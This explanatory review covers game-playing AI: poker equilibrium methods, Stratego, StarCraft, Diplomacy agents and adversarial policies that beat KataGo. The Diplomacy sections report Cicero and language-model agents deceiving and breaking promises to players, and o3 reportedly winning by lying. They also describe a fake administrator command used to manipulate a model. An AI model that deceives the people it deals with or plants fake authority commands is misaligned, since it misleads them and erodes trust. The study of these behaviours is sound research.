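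The later layers appear to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000, the adjusted network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. The caution probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad. The complete network had a rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 for the moves it ranked highest just before the last layer.

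The search used in Leela's training does not share this problem. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the 8,648 puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average. A network that had fully learned to imitate the search would therefore have solved nearly all of them. Leela's network had instead learned habits that work in most training positions but fail in unusual ones. The full engine does find the solutions when given enough search during play, but some similar blind spots in Go programs persist even with more search.

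A network can thus learn much of what a particular search finds, but it is least reliable in rare positions, where checking concrete moves matters most. Each better network also makes the search stronger, so search would stop improving on the network only if the network's own choices were already perfect, like those of the formula for Nim. Jones's best Hex programs came close, matching perfect play on the 9 × 9 board with a search of just 64 positions. Networks for chess and Go are still far from perfect, and the strongest programs for both games continue to search. Poker programs also search when they solve the rest of a hand during play.

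## Hidden information: poker, Stratego and StarCraft

Chess and Go programs can search because the value of a position under perfect play does not depend on how the players reached it. This is not true when a card is hidden, as a small poker game shows. Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Bob has a king. Alice gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only she can see which. She can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet two more chips. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding two chips, in which case the higher card wins.

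Suppose Alice has bet. If she bets only with aces, Bob loses three chips by calling and one by folding, so he should fold. If she bets with either card, half her bets are bluffs and calling breaks even on average, so he should call. Bob has the same card and sees the same bet in both cases, so the value of his position depends on how Alice would play each card she could be holding, including the one she doesn't have.

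Alice's best strategy is to bet with every ace and bluff with half her queens. Two thirds of her bets then come from aces, so Bob loses an average of one chip if he calls, the same as if he folds. Bob's best strategy is to call half the time, so that Alice loses an average of one chip with a queen whether she bluffs or checks. She wins an average of two chips with an ace, which leaves her half a chip ahead per hand on average.

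An ordinary search would not find Alice's strategy. If it assumes that Bob calls half the time, bluffing and checking with a queen look equally good, and it may choose always to check. Bob can then fold to every bet, and Alice's average winnings fall to zero. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives a similar example, using rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. Always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy against an opponent who mixes all three moves equally, but it loses every time if the opponent switches to paper.

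### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

The best strategies for Alice and Bob form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If the players alternate seats, it cannot lose on average. It wins when the opponent makes mistakes that worsen their own result, though usually by less than a strategy designed to exploit those mistakes.

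Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it than equilibrium play would. If Bob folds to every bet, Alice can bet every hand and win one chip each time, instead of the half chip she would average against equilibrium play. Always folding therefore has an exploitability of half a chip per hand, while an equilibrium strategy's is zero.

### Regret matching

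Regret matching is a simple rule for finding an equilibrium. The player keeps a running total for each possible move. After each round, they add to each total how much better or worse that move would have done than the move they made. In the next round, they choose each move with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. The table shows three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The three numbers in a cell are for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

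| Round | Probabilities | Player's move | Opponent's move | Result | Regret totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Paper | Rock | +1 | 0, 3, 0 |

In the first round, paper would have drawn, which is 1 better than losing, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better. In the third round the player wins, so the other two moves lose points. The player is certain to choose paper in round four, which a clever opponent could punish. The strategy in any single round can be bad, but if both players follow the rule, their average strategies over all rounds approach the equilibrium of one third for each move.

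Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) applies the same rule at every decision point in a game. A decision point groups all the positions the player can't tell apart, such as every deal in which Bob has a king and faces a bet. CFR weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that point, leaving out the player's own earlier choices.

Suppose Alice and Bob both start by choosing at random. Half of Alice's bets are bluffs, so Bob regrets folding and calls every bet in round two. Alice now loses three chips whenever she bluffs, so she stops bluffing in round three. Bob then loses three chips whenever he calls, so in round four he calls only a quarter of the time. Their strategies keep shifting back and forth, but the averages approach bluffing half the time for Alice and calling half the time for Bob.

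### Poker programs against people

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folded every hand of a two-player game would lose an average of 750 mbb per hand.

In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Their program, Cepheus, ran a faster form of CFR on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. Its exploitability is just under 1 mbb, so even a perfect opponent playing 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident of finishing ahead. The researchers calculated this figure exactly, which is stronger evidence of the program's strength than any match against people.

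No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size, which makes the game far too large to solve in full. Programs first simplify it by treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six players, considers between one and 14. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) then produces a rough strategy, called a blueprint, for the whole simplified game. DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, had no blueprint for the full game and instead used neural networks to estimate the values of later positions.

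| Program | Opponents | Hands | Winnings (mbb) | Core-hours of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | About 1.5 million |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 leading two-player specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | About 12 million, plus 13 million for experiments |
| Pluribus (2019) | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 12,400 |
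| Five copies of Pluribus (2019) | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately | 10,000 | 32 | 12,400 |

The margins can't be used to rank the programs because the opponents differed. DeepStack's opponents were not all specialists in the two-player game, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands the researchers asked for. Libratus faced stronger opponents over many more hands, so its match is better evidence of superhuman play.

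Luck matters so much in poker that 10,000 hands would have been too few to measure Pluribus's skill reliably, so Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method that removes much of luck's effect. Even then, its estimated win rate of 48 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand had a standard error of 25. The result was statistically significant, but much less decisive than Libratus's. According to Carnegie Mellon University, all 13 professionals had won more than $1 million at poker. Pluribus's blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in server rental.

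### Solving the rest of a hand

These programs calculate a more detailed strategy during play, but they cannot treat the rest of a hand as a separate game. Suppose a program playing as Bob faces a bet and assumes that Alice has an ace two thirds of the time. Under that assumption, calling and folding are equally good, so the program may always fold. Alice could then profitably bluff with every queen, which would make the assumption wrong.

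DeepStack and Libratus avoid this by requiring that the new strategy not let the opponent do better, with any hand they might hold, than they could have done against the old one. Always folding would break this rule, because Alice would gain one chip with a queen instead of losing one. The program can therefore improve its play without becoming easier to exploit, apart from errors in its estimates.

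The three programs differ in how far ahead they look:

- DeepStack looks a few moves ahead. Its neural network takes the probability of every hand each player might hold, and estimates what each of those hands is worth.
- Libratus waits until the later betting rounds, when it can calculate all the way to the end of the hand. When opponents bet an amount missing from its simplified game, it calculates a response to that exact bet. Overnight, it also added bet sizes that the professionals had often used against it.
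- Pluribus stops partway and lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. These are the blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A strategy that is too predictable does badly because the opponents can switch to the continuation that punishes it.

### More than two players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player works one out independently, they will probably choose points from different arrangements and be unevenly spaced. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining strategies from different equilibria always produces another equilibrium.

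In games with more than two players, two may do well at a third's expense, even without agreeing to cooperate. CFR is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games, and no known method finds one efficiently in games this large. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by whether it consistently beat strong human players. Pluribus may have succeeded partly because poker players often fold early, and few hands involve all six to the end. Diplomacy, in which the players also bargain, needs different methods.

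### Joining poker methods to self-play

AlphaZero's training loop needs a value for each position, but positions in a game with hidden cards don't have a definite one. ReBeL, introduced in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), solves this by redefining a position. It treats the game as if both players announced how they would play every possible hand, and a referee who could see the cards carried out their instructions. Everyone could then calculate the probability of each hand from the moves so far. These probabilities, the public cards and the bets form a position with a definite value.

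ReBeL trains its networks through self-play on these enlarged positions and searches the positions with a method such as CFR. It provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and when nothing is hidden it works much like AlphaZero. *Student of Games* (2021) extends the approach with a search tree that grows towards promising moves, as in Go programs. The same algorithm played chess and Go strongly, though well below AlphaZero's level at Go. It also beat the best openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em and the best program at Scotland Yard, a board game about catching a hidden fugitive.

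Both methods need more computation as more information is hidden. A hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that an exact analysis of this game may have to consider 10¹⁸ positions, because it must include what each player thinks the other thinks, and so on.

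Their program, Obscuro, lists the positions consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million, and samples a few hundred. It gives up the theoretical guarantee by ignoring possibilities that matter only at the deeper levels of this reasoning. It then solves the resulting game with a form of CFR, using Stockfish to estimate the value of later positions. Obscuro still scored 85 per cent in 1,000 games against the previous best program and also beat the top-ranked human.

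### Stratego: from DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego has even more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which can be done in more than 10³³ ways, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights.

DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), learned through self-play and used no search. Its training had to keep the players from cycling through the same strategies. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each player keeps switching in response to the other. DeepNash's training penalises a player for moving away from a reference strategy, so the learning settles on a strategy. That strategy becomes the next reference, and the process repeats.

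Perolat and colleagues give an example in which the reference strategy plays heads 99.9 per cent of the time. In the first stage, one player settles on choosing heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent. Later stages approach the equilibrium, in which both players choose heads 50 per cent of the time.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstated its strength. Most top players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. DeepNash was a strong player, but not superhuman. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

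Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and received extra money for each win or draw. These conditions make the result much more convincing than DeepNash's. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

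Ataraxos makes large changes to its strategy early in training, with a strong penalty for becoming too predictable, then reduces both the changes and the penalty. It also searches during play:

1. A separate network guesses the types of the opponent's hidden pieces and produces many possible arrangements.
2. For each candidate move, Ataraxos plays these positions forward up to 40 plies and averages its value network's estimates.
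3. It shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves, but only by a limited amount, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

This search takes about 1.3 seconds per move and raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the search had no penalty for moving away from the network's own strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, well below its level without search. An unrestricted search exploits quirks in the network used to model the opponent, and real opponents don't have those quirks.

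Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and took 163 million games instead of 5.5 billion. Systems built with the same methods beat three leading players at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. They also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

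### StarCraft II and the league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. Self-play can cycle through the same strategies here too. A program may learn an early attack, then a defence against it, then a slower strategy that beats the defence, but forget how to stop the early attack.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. According to DeepMind (2019), this alone was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95 per cent of the time. AlphaStar then trained in a league with three kinds of player for each of the game's three races:

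- The main agent played against itself and past members of the league, meeting those that beat it more often.
- A main exploiter looked only for weaknesses in the main agents.
- Two league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league.

The exploiters forced the main agent to keep its defences against strategies it might otherwise have stopped facing. They did not have to be good all-round players to do this.

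An early version of AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) 5–0 each, in matches shown in January 2019. The conditions favoured AlphaStar, which could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. A different version also played each game, so neither opponent could learn from the previous game. Komincz then won a live game against a version that used a camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with a small force carried by air, and AlphaStar kept sending its army back and forth instead of dealing with the threat.

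The final version of AlphaStar saw the game through an in-game camera view, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races on the public server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players. It played anonymously, so its opponents had little chance to prepare for it.

### OpenAI Five and training without a league

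In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five learned the game without studying human matches, playing mostly against the current version of itself and sometimes against older ones. Its designers also gave it rewards for intermediate goals. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes, so it showed superhuman play only in a restricted version of the game.

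OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for several days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it, some of them repeatedly. An earlier program for one-on-one games had a clearer weakness. It responded badly when players lured the computer-controlled soldiers on its side into chasing them around the map, a situation that had not come up in its training.

More recent results suggest that a league is not always necessary. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game whose map is also partly hidden. During training, the program played only against its current version, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month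 test. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

For these games, Straka and colleagues used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training steps. In tests, this average was usually stronger than the latest version, perhaps because it retained skills that recent opponents no longer challenged. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so the result does not show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without its league. The best human player also won about a quarter of the games, and nobody has measured how often a specially trained opponent could win.

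## Diplomacy: negotiating in natural language

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War, and none of them can get far without help from some of the others. A program has no reason to talk to its opponents in poker or StarCraft II, but a strong Diplomacy program has to make agreements with people, judge whether they will keep them, and decide whether to keep its own.

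### The rules

The players are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. The number of centres also limits how many armies and fleets a player can keep.

Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations. All the players then submit orders at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across the sea. All units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. If a French army attacks a region that a German army occupies, neither moves. If an English fleet supports the attack, France has two units against one and takes the region. Much of the negotiation is therefore about who will support whom.

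No promise is binding. England can promise its support to France and give it to Germany instead, and France will find out only when the orders take effect.

Outright wins are rare, so tournaments stop games at a fixed date and divide the score among the players. One common system gives each player a share proportional to the square of their number of centres. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, and the leader gets 100/238, or 42 per cent. The average score is always one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

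### Why self-play is not enough

Diplomacy has seven players, so self-play loses the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games. The need to cooperate adds another problem. Suppose two allies can capture a city if both attack from the north or both attack from the south. Copies of one program may settle on the south and succeed every time, but the program will then fail with human allies if people customarily attack from the north. More self-play won't fix this, because both conventions work equally well among copies.

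Language is an extreme case, since almost any sound could stand for any meaning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which programs learned to negotiate with each other in messages that people could not understand. The problem also appears in the version of Diplomacy without conversation. DORA, a self-play program for that version, was superhuman when the game had only two players, but it did poorly in games with several people because it did not play as human allies expected.

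### piKL: staying close to human play

A program could instead imitate people, but then it would copy their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a compromise called piKL, which they also applied to chess, Go and the cooperative card game Hanabi. It starts with a model trained to predict human moves. Each player then tries to maximise

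expected value − λ × distance from the human model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The number λ sets how much the distance matters. For fixed opponents, the best policy under this rule gives each move a probability proportional to

human probability × exp(value / λ)

Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B has the higher expected score, 0.30 to A's 0.20.

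| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × e^0.2 = 1.10 | 0.1 × e^0.3 = 0.13 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × e^2 = 6.65 | 0.1 × e^3 = 2.01 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 × e^10 = 19,824 | 0.1 × e^15 = 326,902 | 94% |

The policy barely differs from the human one when λ is high, and nearly always picks the better move when λ is low. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.046. A move that people never make has a probability of zero at any λ, so the program cannot invent conventions of its own.

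In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation. In each round it computes every player's policy against the others' average policies so far, then updates that player's average with the result. As in regret matching, the program uses the averages.

Diplodocus (2022) uses a version of piKL in which each player's λ varies at random, both during self-play training and when choosing moves. It plays only the variant of Diplomacy without conversation. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than any other player who played more than two games. Staying close to human play largely solved the problem that had held DORA back.

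### How Cicero takes a turn

Cicero, from the technology company Meta, adds conversation. Its developers had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through these steps:

1. It predicts everyone's orders. For each opponent, an imitation model looks at the board, recent moves and that opponent's conversation with Cicero, and estimates what a person would do. piKL then shifts the estimate towards orders that would benefit the opponent. Cicero also allows for the other players coordinating in conversations it cannot see.
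2. It chooses its own orders, looking for the highest expected value against these predictions, with a small penalty for orders a person would be unlikely to give after the same conversation. Here λ is only 0.003. On the scale of the example above, an order that people would give one time in a thousand loses about 0.02.
3. It chooses an intent, which combines its own planned orders with orders for the player it is writing to. From the orders this player might plausibly give, it picks the ones that are best for Cicero.
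4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes possible messages to fit the intent. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the message may ask Italy for that support.
5. Filters reject messages that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, for example by warning a player of an attack.

Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its latest orders.

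To teach the language model to follow an intent, the developers labelled each message in the training games with the orders it seemed to refer to. Players lie and change their minds, so the developers did not take these labels from the orders players went on to give. They trained a separate model on conversations that appeared truthful and used it to predict the orders that would follow if the conversation ended at that message. Experts judged that 93 per cent of the language model's unfiltered messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a model that received neither the intent nor the state of the board.

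Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero's moves depend on its opponent's reply. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England and proposes a truce. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that it will, and pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero expects an attack, so it sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England demands that France also give up two important positions, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because moving them away would make it too vulnerable.

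Cicero estimates whether a person who wrote a given message would usually keep to it, and whether breaking the agreement would benefit that person. It does not try to detect lies directly.

### Forty games online

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents' was 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

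This is good evidence that Cicero was strong by that league's standards, but not that it could beat the best players in the world. The league also suited Cicero because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which left little time for detailed plans or awkward questions. Cicero sometimes contradicted itself, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped these errors pass as human ones. It also planned its conversations around the current turn's orders, without accounting for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

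Secrecy may have helped too, since opponents who recognised Cicero might have treated it differently. In the developers' earlier experiments without conversation, some players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" towards the players it talks to, and Meta presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. The design partly supports this. Cicero bases each message on the orders it currently plans to give, and a filter checks for messages that contradict those orders.

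Cicero can describe its current plan truthfully and still break a promise, because it can change its plan after any message. Nothing requires it to warn a player who is relying on the old plan, and its filters may block a message that would reveal an attack. When it discusses later turns, the orders behind its messages come from a model of what people would do, so a promise about next year does not reflect Cicero's own plan. In a test, its filter for contradictions missed about a third of them.

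Cicero's game records contain more serious cases, one of which Peter Park and colleagues describe in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack. A change of plan cannot explain this, because Cicero's agreement with Germany came before its promise to England. The language model may have produced a message that did not match the plan, but England would have been misled either way.

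Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, contrasts such broken promises with the aim that Cicero "never intentionally backstab" its allies, and concludes that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep. The North Sea case is hard to reconcile with that aim, but it does not refute the weaker claim that Cicero was "largely honest". That claim depends on how often Cicero misled people compared with how often it told the truth.

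### Strong tactics, weak persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured this in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other countries. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. This time the players knew that programs were taking part.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which Wongkamjan and colleagues consider strong evidence of superhuman strategy. But Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if it had been exactly as strong as the people. Comparing players in charge of the same country is more informative. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average with every country, from 7.9 against the humans' 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

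To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and took Cicero's from its internal records. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned that order but then gave it. They used a second program to detect broken commitments by comparing players' final orders with what they had said they would do.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
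|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also broke commitments more often, which supports the description of Cicero as largely honest, at least by the standards of Diplomacy. The last column is only a rough guide, because about half the broken commitments the program reported were false alarms. The program also could not detect when a player betrayed a general alliance.

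The players had the opposite impression. They suspected that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They admitted to lying in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero and 2 per cent of those to each other. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were programs. Distrust of programs, rather than the quality of Cicero's arguments, may therefore explain some of its weakness at persuasion.

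Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This suggests that Cicero wins mainly through tactics, although conversation could matter more with people, who respond to it differently.

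### Language models without special training

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a planning system built for Diplomacy, but later agents needed less. Richelieu, from 2024, improved by playing against itself, and DipLLM used a modest amount of extra training on the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models with no training for Diplomacy.

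Their harness, the software that connects a model to the game, describes the board in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemies, the nearest supply centres and all the legal orders. The model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other player from "enemy" to "ally". If the model gives an invalid answer, the harness prompts it again and, after repeated failures, orders the unit to stay where it is.

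In the main test, models from 2025 each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders, so even basic play was still unreliable.

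The models' play depended heavily on their instructions. They tended to leave their units where they were, which rarely wins. When Duffy and colleagues told them to attack and warned that holding still never wins, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 59 to 24 per cent. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that more aggressive instructions also turned GPT-5 from an easily beaten player into a strong one. A low score can therefore reflect poor instructions as much as a lack of ability.

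Conversation did not always help the stronger player. o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 in games without conversation, but their scores were almost level when players could talk. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

### Persuasion and betrayal between models

To test persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six of Turkey's opponents, played by Mistral-Small, considered it an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method, and counted how often an opponent stopped rating Turkey as an enemy. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had little or no effect. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and sincere apologies also did better than reasoned argument.

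The most effective method was a fake administrator command telling the recipient to obey Turkey, which succeeded 31 per cent of the time. This exploits a weakness of language models rather than showing diplomatic skill, and would be unlikely to fool a person. The test also covered only one target model and measured the model's statements about Turkey, not whether it stopped attacking.

Duffy and colleagues then used GPT-4o to identify promises in eight games per model and check whether the next orders kept them. The table gives the share of promises each model broke.

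| Model | Not to interfere | To defend or not attack | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, the models broke between 35 per cent (Gemini) and 51 per cent (Kimi-K2) of their promises. Duffy and colleagues think the models strategically broke the promises that would limit them most, but incompetence could produce a similar pattern. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires an exact order that matches the ally's move, and failing to act counted as breaking a promise. These rates cannot be compared with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, not of promises.

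*AI Diplomacy* began in 2025 as a public competition run by the publisher Every, partly to find out whether models built as faithful assistants would lie to win. Its makers said on Product Hunt that o3 won by lying and betraying allies, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These were the makers' favourite examples from many games, so they do not show how common either behaviour was.

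None of these games included human players. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading language models of late 2026 against expert Diplomacy players, or even against Cicero. *PieArena* (2026), the closest recent comparison, used negotiation exercises from courses at a leading business school and found that a frontier language model did as well as trained students or better. This suggests that newer models may bargain well, but the exercises lack Diplomacy's map, shifting alliances and seven competing players, so they don't show whether the models could win at Diplomacy.

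## Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play prepares a program mainly for opponents that play as it does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo against two adversarial policies, which are players trained to defeat one particular program rather than to play well in general. The stronger policy won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human novices can beat that policy.

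### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues used AlphaZero's training loop. Their main change was that the adversary played every game against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

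In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary's search uses its own network only for its own turns, and on KataGo's turns it picks a move at random according to KataGo's policy. Suppose a trap fails only if KataGo plays one particular reply, which its policy gives a probability of 2 per cent. A search that assumes good play would reject the trap, but the adversary's search finds that it works 98 times in 100.

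This model is exact when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. The researchers also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. This multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits and gave the finished adversary no advantage in tests of up to 128 visits.

A network with random weights loses nearly every game against KataGo, which gives it little to learn from. The adversary therefore started training against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved. It then faced the strongest version, which searched more and more, up to 131,072 visits per move. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's own training.

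### Winning by passing

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass in turn. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game was scored under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard set for computer Go. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary therefore got points for its corner, while KataGo got none for the empty areas that touched the adversary's stray stones.

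This adversary needed only 20 GPU-days of training and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Critics often object that it wins on a technicality, because human players would agree that the stray stones could not survive and remove them before counting, and KataGo would win easily. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style scoring.

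KataGo did lose by the rules it was playing, but the objection limits what the result shows. KataGo lost because it passed too early, which is little evidence of how well it handles the fighting. The attack also worked only when KataGo searched very little, and it was easy to block. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

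### The cyclic attack

The researchers next trained a second adversary against the patched program. It found a weakness that has nothing to do with scoring.

A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it, so a surrounded group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. In the simplified position below, X marks KataGo's stones and O marks the adversary's.

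```
. . . . . O . . . . .
. . O O O a O O O . .
. O X X X X X X X O .
. O X O O O O O X O .
. O X O . O . O X O .
. O X O O O O O X O .
. O X X X X X X X O .
. . O O O O O O O . .
```

The adversary first builds the inner group, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe. Here the inner group has two eyes, so KataGo cannot capture it. Only one empty point next to the ring remains, marked *a*, and the adversary captures all 20 stones by playing there.

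In real games the ring is usually larger and less regular, and its loss decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

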